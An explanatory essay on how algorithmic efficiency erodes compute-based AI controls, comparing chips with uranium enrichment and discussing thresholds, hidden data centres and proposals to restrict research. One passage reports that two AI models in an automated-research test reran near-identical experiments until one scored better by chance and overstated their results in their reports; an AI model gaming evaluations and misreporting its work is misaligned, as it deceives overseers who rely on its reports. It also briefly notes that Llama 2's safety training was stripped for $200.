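Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one, whose worked answers are much more informative than ordinary text. Epoch AI reports that DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the measured capability of the model it learned from while using about 3% of the training compute. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every 8 months, a reduction of that size would equal more than three years of progress.

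The 3% figure does not include the compute used to train the stronger model. Someone must have done that larger training run first, and the student's developer needs access to the stronger model's output. Distillation therefore helps followers catch up much more than it helps anyone reach a new capability. Ho thinks it may partly explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months, with less training compute.

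DistilBERT is a small, old model, so it is weak evidence that a developer could copy a leading 2026 model with 3% of the compute. A student model can also match its teacher on the tasks in its training data and still do worse on others. But a follower who obtains enough output from a strong model can benefit from distillation at once, without years of research.

### Extra compute at the time of use

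Developers can also improve results by using more compute each time a model runs. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length before answering. Ho and his colleague Arden Berg estimated that the first reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute.

Some of that gain comes from the extra training that teaches a model to reason, and some from the longer answers, which the user pays for every time. This suits a government or company that needs a few hard problems solved, but it is expensive for one that wants to run millions of copies. A count of training compute excludes the compute used to produce answers.

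Running a model of a given quality is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark result fell by a factor of five to ten each year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it attributes about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. This is close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training, but the agreement only mildly supports either number, because the threefold figure measures the cost of using models and comes from a few openly available models over a short period.

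### Whether AI will speed up the trend

AI companies increasingly use their models to do AI research. If models could discover better training methods on their own, compute needs might fall much faster than in any of the estimates above. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this. Two leading models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had not seen.

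Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of its improvement on a generous reading, or 15% after adjusting for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and overstated their results in their reports. Newer models whose training data probably included the human method did better but still did not fully match it.

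The test is good evidence that these models could not yet replace researchers on this kind of project. But it covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that publicly available models are improving rapidly on abilities relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

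Models can also speed up research without inventing anything. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. Models may be especially well suited to selecting better training data, because they can try many selections and measure which one works. Patel and Han found that data accounted for most of the gains in small runs, so automating this work could help small developers considerably.

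A shortage of compute might limit the speed-up, because a method that helps only in large runs is hard to discover or use without them. Ho leans towards thinking this constraint will be strong. Davidson thinks it will be weak, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, too short a time for the size of their runs to change much. He illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a yearly gain of about 3-fold falls to 2.5-fold if compute stays constant. Davidson has asked the companies to publish how their newest methods perform in smaller runs, which could settle much of the disagreement.

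## Whether efficiency gains defeat controls on AI computing power

If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given ability, a rule that covers only the largest training runs will eventually miss runs that matter. Some researchers conclude that such rules are misguided. Others reply that the largest developers also benefit from better methods and usually reach new abilities first, so watching them still gives governments time to prepare. Governments could also lower the compute threshold, but they would then have to watch many more people.

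### Compute and uranium

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with uranium in an appendix. Uranium ore is made into a concentrate called yellowcake, which is then processed into low- or highly enriched uranium. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that fall below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive, and their products have safe and harmful uses. Inspectors can measure both uranium and compute. Sastry and colleagues credit nuclear accounting, inspections and export controls with helping to keep proliferation slow, and suggest tracking advanced chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way.

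Chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment in one respect, because some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the example of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits.

Sastry and colleagues also list ways the comparison fails. Chips aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them the way they detect nuclear material. Highly enriched uranium has few uses, while a capable model has many. Nuclear controls also took decades to develop, mostly in response to crises. And a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing and data is the material it processes.

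A secret enrichment plant needs tonnes of uranium however good its machines are, so inspectors can look for the uranium instead of the plant. They can't track training data in the same way, because anyone can copy text. Control of AI therefore depends almost entirely on controlling the chips. Kemp thinks the equivalent nuclear controls, those on enrichment machines, stopped working decades ago. But advanced chips are much harder to make than a basic 1960s centrifuge, so his history doesn't show that controls on them would fail.

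In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero argue that the differences between AI and nuclear technology outweigh the similarities. They accept that few actors have enough compute to build advanced models, but say that nuclear technology has a sharp line between civil and military use that AI lacks. That line is less sharp than they suggest, since making ordinary reactor fuel completes most of the work of making weapon-grade uranium. Their stronger argument is that very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly. They would put more effort into agreements about how states use AI, such as a joint American and Chinese promise to limit its use in influence operations. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) similarly objects that the nuclear comparison raises unrealistic hopes and distracts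 from practical rules for particular sectors.

### Which kind of progress lasers resemble

Lasers may reduce the space and electricity needed for each SWU, just as better chips make each operation cheaper, but only better algorithms reduce the amount of work needed for a given result. A limit in SWU would therefore mean the same thing after a switch to lasers, as would a limit in FLOP after a switch to better chips. But when algorithms improve, the same FLOP limit allows a more capable model.

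Better enrichment technology doesn't reduce the separative work needed for one weapon, but Holdren estimates that an efficient weapon design might halve it. Designers can't keep repeating that saving, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. For AI, estimates imply that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every two to eighteen months. Sastry and colleagues say it is unclear what the limits to this are, if there are any.

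The target is also much better defined for uranium. The IAEA's significant quantity has been a workable standard because the amount of material in a weapon changes little. Nobody has established how capable a model must be to be dangerous, and proposals for international agreements set very different limits. Koopmanschap and Barten found that four of the eight proposals they examined would ban training above a set amount of compute. One set the threshold at 10²⁴ FLOP, another at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷, a thousandfold range. The proposal with the lowest threshold would also monitor runs above 10²² FLOP and clusters of more than 16 H100 chips. The level of capability that is dangerous may also change, because a model that could break into most computer systems today might achieve little after defenders have used better models to repair those systems.

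Laser enrichment still has no commercial plant after five decades, and parts of SILEX are secret. By contrast, many AI methods appear in public papers, and competitors can adopt them within months. This difference in openness may be shrinking, because leading AI developers now publish less. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing of the kind about GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods still spread through leaks, independent discovery and employees who change jobs, much as centrifuge designs have.

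The most important difference is that people can copy a trained model. A thief needs to take 25 kg of enriched uranium to have enough for one weapon, and the owner can notice the loss. Copying a model's weights, the numbers set during training, leaves the original in place and lets the thief make any number of further copies. Sastry and colleagues point out that knowing how a nuclear weapon works is often not enough to build one, whereas someone with the weights no longer needs the compute used to train the model. They cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one graphics chip and $200.

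Controls on compute would keep some value even after a leak, because running a model on a large scale also takes many chips. They could limit a government that wanted to run millions of copies at once, but they would do little to stop a group that needed only one copy to answer a few questions.

Laser enrichment is therefore a fairly good model for the effect of better chips but a poor one for the effect of better algorithms. Like lasers, though, both kinds of progress make a hidden site harder to find, because it needs a smaller building and less power.

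### Why fixed thresholds go out of date

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may need extra scrutiny. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that neither number had a published scientific justification and that better data and methods are weakening the link between compute and performance.

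Some of Hooker's evidence is about model size. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the average best score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it looks, because training compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on much more text can use as much compute as a large one.

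Newer data from Epoch AI measures compute directly and supports Hooker's argument better. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of training compute alongside scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
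| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

The European threshold covers the first three models but not Kimi K2.5, which scored far above GPT-4 and close to GPT-5. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough, because Epoch AI labels GPT-5's compute figure speculative and the margins of error on the two scores overlap. The comparison with GPT-4 is much more reliable. In under three years, Kimi K2.5 overtook GPT-4 despite being comfortably below the threshold that GPT-4 exceeds.

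A developer can also improve a model in ways that training compute doesn't measure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra compute during use could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as one above it. The effect has limits, since a model at GPT-4's level might not make good use of 100,000 times more compute per answer. But a threshold that included this compute would depend on what each user does with the model, which is harder to regulate. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

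Hooker also shows how developers could exploit unclear definitions. The American order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological data. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Rules also often don't specify how to count a system that combines several models, or whether to count the parts of a model that are inactive for a given input.

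These objections are more serious for a ban than for a duty to notify the government. Hooker is right that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which amount of compute, and a ban set at the wrong threshold would stop harmless models and allow dangerous ones. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registration has little downside, and that thresholds based on compute or cost may be the only workable option until agencies can evaluate models well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends compute thresholds as one tool among many, to be combined with tests of what models can do.

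### How efficiency can still leave warning time

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities spread as training becomes cheaper, but they show why this needn't make large compute irrelevant. In their model, a developer who invests i dollars gets performance

p = fₐ(fₕ(i)),

where fₕ converts money into operations and fₐ converts operations into performance. Hardware progress improves fₕ, and algorithmic progress improves fₐ. Both have an access effect, which is that a given performance costs less over time, and a performance effect, which is that a given budget buys more performance.

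The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the advances that let a small developer match last year's leader also let the leader improve. Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual who all benefit from the same advances. The large investor reaches a new ability first, then the company, then the individual, by which time the large investor has moved well ahead. If the ability is dangerous, a government watching the large investor can learn of it before the others have it.

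A simple calculation gives an idea of how long that warning might be. Suppose the leader uses R times as much compute as a follower, and the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's current ability after

t = ln R / ln g

years. With a hundredfold difference in compute, that is about 4.6 years at the 2.7-fold yearly fall that Ho and colleagues estimated, and two years at a tenfold fall. The warning could last longer if the leader keeps its best methods secret, and it would be much shorter if the leader released or lost the model itself.

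Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this period to prepare. Developers could use the leading models to find software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models, and governments could tighten checks on the laboratory materials needed to make a pathogen. This works best where defence is at least as easy as attack. In biology, attack may be easier, and even a much better model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker one helped to design.

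The leader's advantage can also shrink, because once a model does a task nearly perfectly, further improvement adds little and followers catch up. Handwriting recognition reached that stage in the early 2000s. Sastry and colleagues therefore think that how much efficiency gains weaken controls depends on whether relative or absolute capability matters more. Controls on large compute remain useful against a threat that only the best model of the day can pose, but they lose their effect on a threat that any model above some fixed level of capability can pose, because reaching that level takes less and less compute.

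### How quickly frontier abilities spread

Recent measurements show a much shorter lag than the calculation suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, and that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, although GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model at the time scored 60.

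The true lag is probably longer than four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two compared with private tests, which would make it seven or eight months. Some of that difference may come from faults at the companies that host open models for the private tests. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, expects open models to keep trailing closed ones but warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities they lack. In practical work, at least in software, the lag is shrinking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding and agentic tasks as the closed models, whereas nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025.

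These figures don't mean that small developers can train a leading model within months. The companies behind the best open models have a lot of compute, and they may learn from the output of closed models. But once they publish the weights, nobody else has to repeat the training. The several-year calculation applies to a follower who has to train the model alone, which is rare at present.

Epoch AI found that a single top gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. A dangerous ability could therefore be available on a home computer about a year after it first appears. A rule about training compute could lengthen that delay only if it covered the developers who release their weights and affected what they release.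 A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP can miss such a developer, as Kimi K2.5 shows.

### What lowering the threshold would involve

Lawmakers can plan for thresholds to go out of date. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing them at least once a year. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to change its threshold and add benchmarks by a delegated act, which doesn't need full parliamentary approval, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Regulators can also classify a model as highly capable under the Act on the basis of benchmarks and other technical evidence. The law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* explains this provision with the example of a developer who uses a large model to train a smaller one with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators could use the same provision for a model like Kimi K2.5. The Institute for Law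 & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat training compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even without a formal threshold.

It is less clear whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. A regulator with few staff would want to raise the threshold to reduce that workload, while one worried about a fixed level of capability would want to lower it, because ever smaller runs can reach that level. At the rate in the earlier worked example, the threshold would have to fall tenfold about every 27 months to keep covering the same capabilities.

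Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover the top 5-10% of models each year, ranked on several measures of risk. This would keep the workload predictable, but as other models improved, a model with a given dangerous ability would drop out of the top tenth without becoming any safer. The proposal therefore suits risks that come from being ahead of other models but is a poor fit for those that come from the ability itself.

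*Training Compute Thresholds* describes "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for the quality of the methods, as more promising. This measure is closer to what regulators care about, but to calculate it they would need to know each developer's methods in detail, and developers have good commercial reasons to keep these secret.

Lowering the threshold in plain FLOP is simpler, but it brings in smaller developers. At the rental prices and chip speeds that Sastry and colleagues used in early 2024, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $500 million, which only large companies could afford. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $5 million, within reach of many start-ups, and chips have become cheaper since. Sastry and colleagues want to exclude small-scale computing from controls because monitoring it would threaten privacy and give governments too much power over an ordinary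 tool. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was an AI chip for data centres, so controls could leave nearly all computing alone, although each reduction in the threshold makes that harder.

### Finding hidden data centres

Someone planning to break the rules would not report their training run, so a low threshold is useful only if inspectors can find small, undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how the signs of a site weaken as it gets smaller. The table combines their findings with the earlier example, in which each H100 runs for 90 days.

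| H100 chips, or equivalent | Power | Training compute in 90 days | What an observer might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | A site that is difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

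Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 chips are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They rely on a program by Joshua Clymer that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. This is a single analysis with few small sites, and intelligence agencies might do better. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if their owners try to hide them.

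Satellite images can help find data centres, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says they are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Electricity records have the same weakness. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the 0.1-megawatt threshold, inspectors would also have to consider millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use.

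Some important training runs are already too small for satellites to find reliably. On the assumptions of the worked example, supplying Kimi K2.5's estimated training compute would take about 1,900 H100s running for 90 days and drawing 2 to 3 megawatts. A developer would need more compute for experiments, but could spread them over time. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 17 times as many chips, which would be much harder to hide. For now, physical detection works better for the largest runs than for those that produce models a few months behind the leading ones.

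Inspectors would have other sources, as they do with enrichment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records, news reports and inspections of suspicious sites. It also proposes borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking a plant's design, in this case to make sure a declared data centre has no hidden rooms full of chips. These methods would work poorly against a site that was underwater or otherwise well hidden and had strict security.

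Tracking chips is more promising because it doesn't depend on how large a site is. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, since so few companies make them. This would partly do for AI training what uranium accounting does for enrichment. The main gap is chips sold before tracking began. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the rest but might leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for hundreds of training runs the size of Kimi K2.5's.

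Their analysis also leaves out gaming chips, which developers might one day link over the internet to train a large model. Sastry and colleagues considered training on that scale infeasible in 2024 but saw no fundamental obstacle to it. If it became practical, inspectors would have to monitor hardware in millions of homes, and Sastry and colleagues expect governments would need to rely more on other tools.

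## Whether to restrict the research that makes control harder

Better algorithms shrink the training runs that inspectors have to find, so some people want governments to slow the research that produces those algorithms. Uranium enrichment is a partial precedent, because American law has for decades controlled information about new ways of separating isotopes, even when a private inventor discovers them. Supporters and critics of limits on AI research cite the nuclear case, but they disagree about what governments did.

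### Restricted Data and the duty to report

The US government can normally classify only information that it owns or controls. The Atomic Energy Act makes an exception for Restricted Data, which covers nuclear weapons and the production of material for them, including by enrichment. Aftergood (2007) explained in *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* that the Act lets the government classify all information on these subjects that it has not already declassified, whoever produced it.

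The Act also requires people to report nuclear inventions, because officials can't classify one they haven't heard of. Under section 151c, anyone in the United States who makes an invention or discovery useful for producing or using special nuclear material must tell the Energy Department, unless they have applied for a patent. The exception probably lets few inventions go unnoticed, since the government sees patent applications too.

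The NRC described the procedure when it denied the physicists' petition in 2013. The procedure dates from 1 August 1972, when the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American nuclear programme, published a notice on "novel methods of isotope separation". The Energy Department reads the inventor's report and advises on how to classify the information, components and technology. If any of it is Restricted Data, the inventor has to protect it as the Act requires. The notice came out almost two years before scientists at Livermore reported enriching uranium with lasers, so the procedure was in place before anyone had publicly shown that the method worked.

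The US government classified parts of SILEX even though a private foreign company had invented it, which shows how far these rules can extend. Aftergood called the case "the rarest of birds" in American classification policy. Section 151c applies only to people in the United States, but the 1999 treaty with Australia let the two governments share Restricted Data and protect it in both countries. The US government would have had much less influence over an inventor in a country with no such agreement. Acton asked whether the government could even have stopped Silex Systems from taking the process elsewhere if the NRC had refused a licence.

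The secrecy around SILEX is also incomplete. The paper Aftergood wrote about, from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the process in new detail.

### Secrecy did not slow the research

These rules control who learns about an enrichment method, but they do little to limit how fast authorised researchers improve it. The US government funded AVLIS, negotiated a treaty to bring SILEX to America and later licensed two plants, rather than trying to hold laser enrichment back.

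The slow progress of laser enrichment is poor evidence that restricting research works, because the largest programmes had official permission and generous public funding and still ran into engineering problems.

Secrecy may have slowed imitators, though it is hard to tell by how much. Classifying SILEX can't prevent others from inventing something similar, and Snyder's 2021 slides for the National Academies mention more signs that researchers were thinking about industrial-scale production.

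### The argument on LessWrong

In 2026 Adam Scholl started an exchange about this on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. He wrote that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence (an AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) on a laptop. He supported bans on AI data centres because they could delay superintelligence by years while training remains inefficient. But he expected someone to eventually create it unless governments adopted controls far more invasive than the IAEA's.

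Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum, replied that governments could halt research into better algorithms if it was about to make dangerous training possible on home computers. He argued that this would be no more invasive than nuclear controls, because the IAEA had "heavily curtailed" research into making nuclear weapons more cheaply and efficiently.

Another commenter answered with the example of laser enrichment. As far as the commenter knew, basic research that might lead to a cheap and hard-to-monitor enrichment method is legal everywhere. Academics keep inventing new lasers and new ways to separate isotopes with them, and publish the results. In the 1980s, the commenter's doctoral adviser wrote a book with a chapter on laser isotope separation. He or she suggested directions for future research there but did not mention that the work might be dangerous. The commenter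 expected the authorities to intervene only when someone was explicitly developing a system to enrich uranium by the kilogram, but had low confidence in this account.

Habryka was wrong to credit the IAEA with restricting research. The agency inspects nuclear material and plants but cannot ban or classify research. The closest it comes is the Additional Protocol, which requires governments to declare some nuclear research, as South Korea did in 2004. In the United States, secrecy law imposes some of the restrictions he attributed to the IAEA.

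The commenter, however, underestimated that law. A scientist in the United States who invents a useful way to enrich uranium must report it long before building anything, and may then be unable to publish it. But the commenter was right that general laser science is unrestricted. Researchers can openly study isotope separation for medicine, for example, or test condensation repression on substitutes for uranium. The table shows where American law applies and what the closest equivalents in AI would be.

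| Stage | Uranium enrichment in the United States | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Researchers publish freely on lasers and on how molecules absorb light | Mathematics and general computer science |
| A new method | The inventor must report it, and the Energy Department may classify it | A training method that needs less compute |
| Large-scale use | The operator needs an NRC licence | A training run above a compute threshold |

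Habryka largely accepted the commenter's description and suggested a similar boundary for AI. Related work in computer science would remain unrestricted, but researchers who tried to publish a method that doubled training performance could expect a visit from the authorities.

That boundary would be much harder to draw in AI. A better laser can be used for enrichment only after someone adapts it to uranium, and uranium work is fairly easy to recognise. But a better training method can help build harmless and dangerous models alike without adaptation. A version of Restricted Data for AI would therefore cover much of mainstream AI research, whereas the nuclear rules cover a small specialist field.

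### Proposals to restrict AI research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²².

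Because developers could still improve their models through better algorithms, the treaty would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. The second kind could presumably include ways to train a large model on chips scattered across many small sites. Laser enrichment research would be its nuclear counterpart, if laser plants turn out to be harder to find.

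The compute limit would not stay effective for long without some control on research. By the estimates in the earlier worked example, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match one of today's 10²⁶ FLOP runs within one to ten years. A treaty meant to last for decades would need to slow the research or keep lowering the limit.

Restrictions on research would be harder to verify than restrictions on training. Inspectors could track chips, but they would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and similar sources to find forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that their proposed treaty would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information during inspections and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They think racing towards superintelligence is worse, but they also say the political will for a treaty does not yet exist.

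By one estimate, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. A ban on algorithm research in only one country would have the same weakness. Secrecy law also had to deal with foreign inventors in the case of SILEX, but that was a single process from a close ally, whereas researchers in many countries work on AI algorithms.

Some members of Congress want a national ban anyway. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar said a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

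Casar's idea has the advantage of targeting the change that could most speed up algorithmic progress, while leaving human researchers free to work and publish. But it would be hard to define, because lawmakers would have to decide whether it covers work like GPT-5.6 Sol's post-training of Luna, and whether a researcher may use AI to write ordinary training code.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, favours openness. In *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap he discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and his co-authors imagine the United States and China being extremely transparent about their AI research, so that neither feels pressure to race. This could build trust, but if the two countries published their best methods, smaller developers could use them to train stronger models while staying below a compute threshold. Sharing the information only between the two governments would reduce that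 risk.

### Small experiments and industrial money

Researchers can test many ideas with little compute, which makes a research ban difficult to enforce. The MIRI treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, a set that cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed in the worked example, those chips would take 18 days to complete 10²² FLOP, the most a run could use without approval. The largest runs in Patel and Han's experiments used 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a small team with the same chips could complete each one in under half an hour, and about a thousand in 18 days, without exceeding any compute limit. One participant in the LessWrong exchange concluded that governments would have to suppress the research itself or its publication.

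Habryka agreed that some of this research would need to be suppressed, but he thought independent researchers would not get far without industrial investment. He was about 85% confident that curtailing large industrial projects would be enough.

Some evidence supports his view. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest efficiency gains appear only in large runs, so people limited to small experiments might not discover which methods matter most. Habryka guessed that about half of algorithmic progress depends on growth in hardware. If so, freezing the hardware would halve the rate of algorithmic progress, and a hundredfold fall would take 112 months instead of the 56 it takes at Ho and colleagues' rate.

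Another forum user tested a freeze with a forecasting model. Stopping the growth of compute at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, while stopping it two years later delayed it by only about a year. The model relies on uncertain inputs, including surveys, so the exact dates deserve little weight. But a later freeze would plausibly cause a shorter delay, because developers would already have more chips.

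The history of the transformer is mixed evidence. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, so industrial funding paid for the most important gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the Google researchers trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips. That run took roughly 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the 16 chips allowed under the MIRI treaty could complete in about an hour. Inventing the transformer therefore did not require a huge run, although Google's later investment showed how valuable the design was at large scale.

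Nick Tarleton, another participant, thought that purely theoretical work might produce a much more efficient kind of AI. This is probably the most important disagreement in the exchange. If progress depends on large experiments, governments could license big projects and mostly leave individuals alone. But if a few theorists could find a far better method on their own, licensing would miss them, and stopping them would require much more intrusive controls.

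Licensing could also remove some of the warning that governments rely on. One participant guessed that curbing industrial research would slow work on the core ideas only a little, but would greatly slow the products and demonstrations that alert the public. Experts who follow the theory might still foresee the danger, but they would have less evidence to show a sceptical government.

### Stigma, speech and approved code

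Habryka also expected social stigma to discourage much of the research. A world willing to adopt strict controls on AI would probably also disapprove of the research, so fewer talented people would go into it and fewer investors would fund it. Tarleton agreed that stigma would reduce the need for coercion.

Laser enrichment suggests that stigma has limits. Many people abhor nuclear weapons, but this has not made laser isotope separation a disreputable subject, as the adviser's book illustrates. Research that makes a danger easier to create may attract much less disapproval than the danger itself, especially when the research has good uses, and AI algorithms have far more of these than isotope separation does.

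Tarleton had another reason to doubt that the nuclear precedent would carry over. Very few people want to improve nuclear weapons independently, but many would probably want to work on AI algorithms if institutions had to stop. Preventing them would require more restrictions on speech. Restricting speech has been difficult even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Courts might be even less willing to block a paper about a training method, because its danger is harder to demonstrate than that of a bomb design.

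Controls on hardware would avoid some of these problems. Habryka suggested requiring AI chips that cost more than $1,000 to run only approved code, as phones and game consoles already do. Tarleton at first considered this drastically more invasive than nuclear controls because it would restrict far more people. He later accepted that it might not be more invasive if ordinary processors remained unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply. He also pointed out that no law forces phone makers to restrict code, and that people who dislike the restriction can buy other devices.

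The scheme would leave researchers free to discuss ideas while limiting where they could test them. It would not cover the millions of AI chips already sold, unless their owners replaced or modified them. Someone would also have to decide which programs to approve, and a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one.

### Useful research that a ban could stop

A broad ban on isotope separation research would have held back work in medicine and physics, as the debate between Raizen and Slakey illustrates. Nickel-64 makes up only about 1% of natural nickel, and doctors could use it to produce copper-64, which shows promise for medical scans and cancer treatment. Calcium-48 is useful for diagnosing osteoporosis and for a physics experiment on the mass of the neutrino. Both are very expensive because the only general method for separating such isotopes is more than 80 years old. American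 law allows for better methods because it focuses on nuclear material.

AI rules would have trouble being as selective. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire* criticises the plan to halt superintelligence in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The critique argues that a ban on publishing AI research would also hinder safety research, because the two overlap heavily. It also warns that an approaching ban could create a "crisis mode". If developers rushed to finish their work before the ban took effect, the policy could briefly speed up the research it was meant to stop.

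Scher and colleagues say they would restrict only research that moves AI towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty. That would protect safety work in principle, but officials would have to judge individual projects. A study of how a model works internally, for example, might help developers make it safer but also show them how to train models with less compute.

Governments could instead copy the reporting duty in section 151c without the secrecy or the ban. Companies that need approval for large training runs would have to tell a regulator privately about any method that greatly reduces the compute required. The regulator could then see how fast a threshold was going out of date. The regulator would still miss methods found by independent researchers, and it would hold many companies' best methods in one place, where a single theft could spread them all.
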